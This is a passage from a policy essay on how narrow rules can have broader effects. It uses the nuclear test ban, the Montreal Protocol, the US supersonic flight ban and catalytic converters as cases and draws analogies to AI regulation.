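In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones. Public alarm helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed on August 5, 1963. Governments also hoped the treaty would slow the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons.

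The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It prohibits underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's territory, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. The signatories could therefore keep testing underground if they buried the explosions deep enough to contain the debris. The counts below are based on the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

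| Tests | 1945–1963 | 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| US, Soviet and British, above ground or under water | 457 | 0 |
| US, Soviet and British, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| French, Chinese and Indian, all kinds | 9 | 247 |

The three signatories averaged 31 tests a year through 1963 and 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the last of them stopped. The earlier average is low partly because they tested little in the 1940s and paused from late 1958 until September 1961. Testing peaked in 1962, when the world's nuclear powers set off 178 explosions, and no later year had more than 79. The treaty may have helped keep the number down, but it didn't stop large testing programs.

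Weapons development continued as well. By 1970 the United States was deploying missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The treaty did make some work harder, such as studying high-altitude explosions or testing very large bombs. The Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb in the atmosphere in 1961, while the largest American underground test, in 1971, was about 5 megatons. But by then military planners mostly wanted smaller warheads that would fit on missiles.

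The Nuclear Museum quotes the US State Department's view that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development but set an important precedent for arms control. It also quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. A lawful substitute can thus constrain newcomers if it is expensive enough, even when established powers can easily afford it. But India, which signed the treaty, could still afford to test underground in 1974, and France and China refused to sign and carried out 69 more atmospheric tests between them.

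American military chiefs also made their support for the treaty conditional on the government continuing a vigorous program of underground tests, and President Kennedy agreed. Later treaties went further. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. But the historian Paul Boyer (1984) described how American activism against nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, partly because the treaty made the danger seem less urgent. Leicht similarly worries that a narrow fix for chatbots could reduce pressure for broader laws.

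### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to reduce their production and consumption of listed gases, and later amendments turned the reductions into a phase-out.

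The gases restricted by the Montreal Protocol also trap heat, so making less of them slowed global warming, even though the treaty was written to protect the ozone layer. Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, compared actual emissions with scenarios in which nobody had discovered the threat to ozone. They found that the protocol alone had already done far more for the climate than the first round of cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty written to limit global warming. The World Meteorological Organization's 2010 ozone assessment put the reduction in that year's emissions at the equivalent of about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly five times Kyoto's first target.

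The avoided warming was equal to 7 to 12 years of growth in carbon dioxide concentrations, according to Environmental Protection's *NOAA Report Finds Efforts to Protect Earth's Ozone Layer Also Helped Slow* (2007). Earlier measures, such as the 1978 American ban on most CFC spray cans, account for some of it.

Later estimates are even larger because they extend further into the future. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) modeled a world in which CFC use kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2100, that world was about 2.5 degrees Celsius warmer than one with the protocol. The gases themselves caused 1.7 degrees of this warming. Most of the rest occurred because plants damaged by ultraviolet light absorbed less carbon dioxide. The estimate depends on the implausible assumption that governments would have done nothing about CFCs for a century, even as the damage became obvious.

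The climate benefit was so large because the same gases depleted ozone and warmed the climate. A manufacturer couldn't keep making CFCs and remove only their effect on ozone. But it could switch to another gas, and the protocol didn't require that gas to be harmless to the climate.

Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but do trap heat. Kilogram for kilogram, the refrigerant HFC-134a warms the climate about an eighth as much as CFC-12, which it often replaced, but demand for cooling was growing quickly. In 2009, Velders and colleagues projected that by 2050, HFC emissions could warm the climate as much as 9 to 19 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. IGSD's *Reducing Production of Super Greenhouse Gas Under Montreal Protocol* (2012), a campaign group's account of another paper, reported that less harmful substitutes were already available.

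In 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs as well. The World Meteorological Organization estimated in 2022 that the agreement would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100. This was a second kind of spillover, in which the members used their existing reporting rules, technical panels and compliance fund for poorer countries to control gases that posed no threat to ozone. Legislators could reuse AI audit rules in the same way.

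### The supersonic speed limit

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by having military aircraft produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. Dourado (2023), an economist who campaigns to allow supersonic flight, reports that about 73 percent of the people surveyed said they could live with the booms indefinitely, but about 3 percent of the population filed complaints.

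In March 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States without special permission. In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency explains that it aimed to protect people from sonic booms rather than to limit speed. It set a speed limit because researchers had not found an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. The limit was simple to enforce and would prevent all booms.

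The ban on supersonic flight over land also removed much of the reward for building a quieter supersonic aircraft, because an airline that bought one still couldn't have flown it at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles. A limit on noise, rather than speed, would have given engineers a target.

#### How much the ban changed

No supersonic airliner is in service today, but the ban is only one of several causes. The United States had abandoned its own project before the ban. The House voted 215 to 204 in March 1971 to end its funding, and the Senate declined to restore it, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*. Costs, technical problems and opposition to the noise had all counted against the aircraft.

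Concorde, the British-French airliner, was in trouble before the ban too. According to Heritage Concorde, Pan Am canceled its options to buy the aircraft on January 31, 1973, about seven weeks before the FAA issued its rule. The ban may still have contributed, because the FAA had proposed it in 1970 and airlines could see it coming. The oil crisis late in 1973 made Concorde even less attractive because it burned so much fuel. Manufacturers built only 20 Concordes, and 14 carried passengers, mostly across the Atlantic, until 2003.

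*Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016) argues for repealing the ban on supersonic flight over land, but concedes that the ban "merely contributed" to Concorde's commercial failure. Dourado and Hammond think it did much more damage to smaller supersonic business jets. Without it, they argue, companies might have started by selling to a few rich customers and gradually learned to build cheaper, quieter aircraft. Gulfstream estimated that only a quarter of flights by small civil aircraft were over water. In a survey of business jet operators, most put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero if the ban stayed and at 50 percent if it ended.

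These figures are good evidence that the ban reduced demand. They can't establish that affordable supersonic jets would otherwise exist, since people can easily say they might buy an aircraft that nobody has built or priced. The ban also didn't apply to military aircraft, and American spy planes kept flying at more than three times the speed of sound. The rule therefore restricted the civil market without removing the country's ability to fly that fast.

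#### Moving to a noise standard

President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal the ban. The agency published a proposal on July 2, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. Under the proposal, civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 if any boom's pressure at ground level stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of the strongest booms in the Oklahoma City tests. The House had passed a bill in March to require a similar change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The FAA aims to finish its rules by mid-2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026).

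An aircraft can meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock wave upward. If the aircraft flies high enough and not too fast, the boom never reaches the surface. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025.

The new standard would still restrict speed for now. Dourado and Hammond put the Mach cutoff limit at about Mach 1.2 from 35,000 feet, while Concorde flew at Mach 2. NASA is testing an aircraft shaped to make a much softer boom, but the FAA's proposal wouldn't allow even a soft boom above the limit. A rule aimed precisely at a harm can therefore constrain a capability when nobody knows how to use it without causing the harm. The constraint will weaken if engineers make aircraft quieter, just as a chatbot law's constraint would weaken if a company built a better filter.

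### When a narrow rule reaches further

The Montreal Protocol had a large climate benefit because the gases it restricted also caused warming. The supersonic ban restricted speed itself and probably did a lot to discourage small fast jets. The test ban and China's AI rules had less effect on general capability, because weapons designers could move their tests underground and AI developers could train models before offering them to the public.

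The test ban is the most useful of these cases for anyone who hopes to restrict AI through its inputs. The ban didn't slow nuclear weapons development much, even though tests were an essential input, because underground tests could supply most of the same information. Local limits on data centers have the same weakness.

Most companion and deepfake laws also leave companies a substitute, such as a filter or an age check. A ban on offering any AI agent that can operate a computer without supervision would be closer to the supersonic ban. But it would cost companies and their customers far more, so legislators would face more pressure to replace it with a rule about harm, as Connecticut did when it dropped its "capable of" clause.

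The way companies comply with a law can also produce a spillover, even one unrelated to what triggers the law. In 1970 Congress required large cuts in pollution from new cars. Carmakers met the limits by installing catalytic converters, which leaded gasoline ruins, so millions of drivers had to switch to unleaded fuel. Between 1976 and 1980, average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent. Regulators were also reducing lead in gasoline directly, so the converters account for only part of the drop. An AI law could have a similar effect if the cheapest way to comply required a less capable model.

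Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially when they were chosen with their outcomes already known. A random sample of laws might include some with strict triggers and no wider effect, or with cheap substitutes that companies never adopted. It is also easy to decide in hindsight what counted as a substitute. In 1987 few people could have predicted how quickly manufacturers would switch to HFCs or how much those gases would later matter.

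The results aren't comparable in size either, because scientists can calculate the warming effect of a tonne of gas fairly well, but nobody can count the supersonic jets that companies would have built without the ban. The older cases also concern physical things that are hard to hide or move. Governments can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, and a gas factory needs equipment and raw materials. A developer can copy a finished model to another country in hours, so AI companies may find substitutes faster than aircraft makers or weapons laboratories did.
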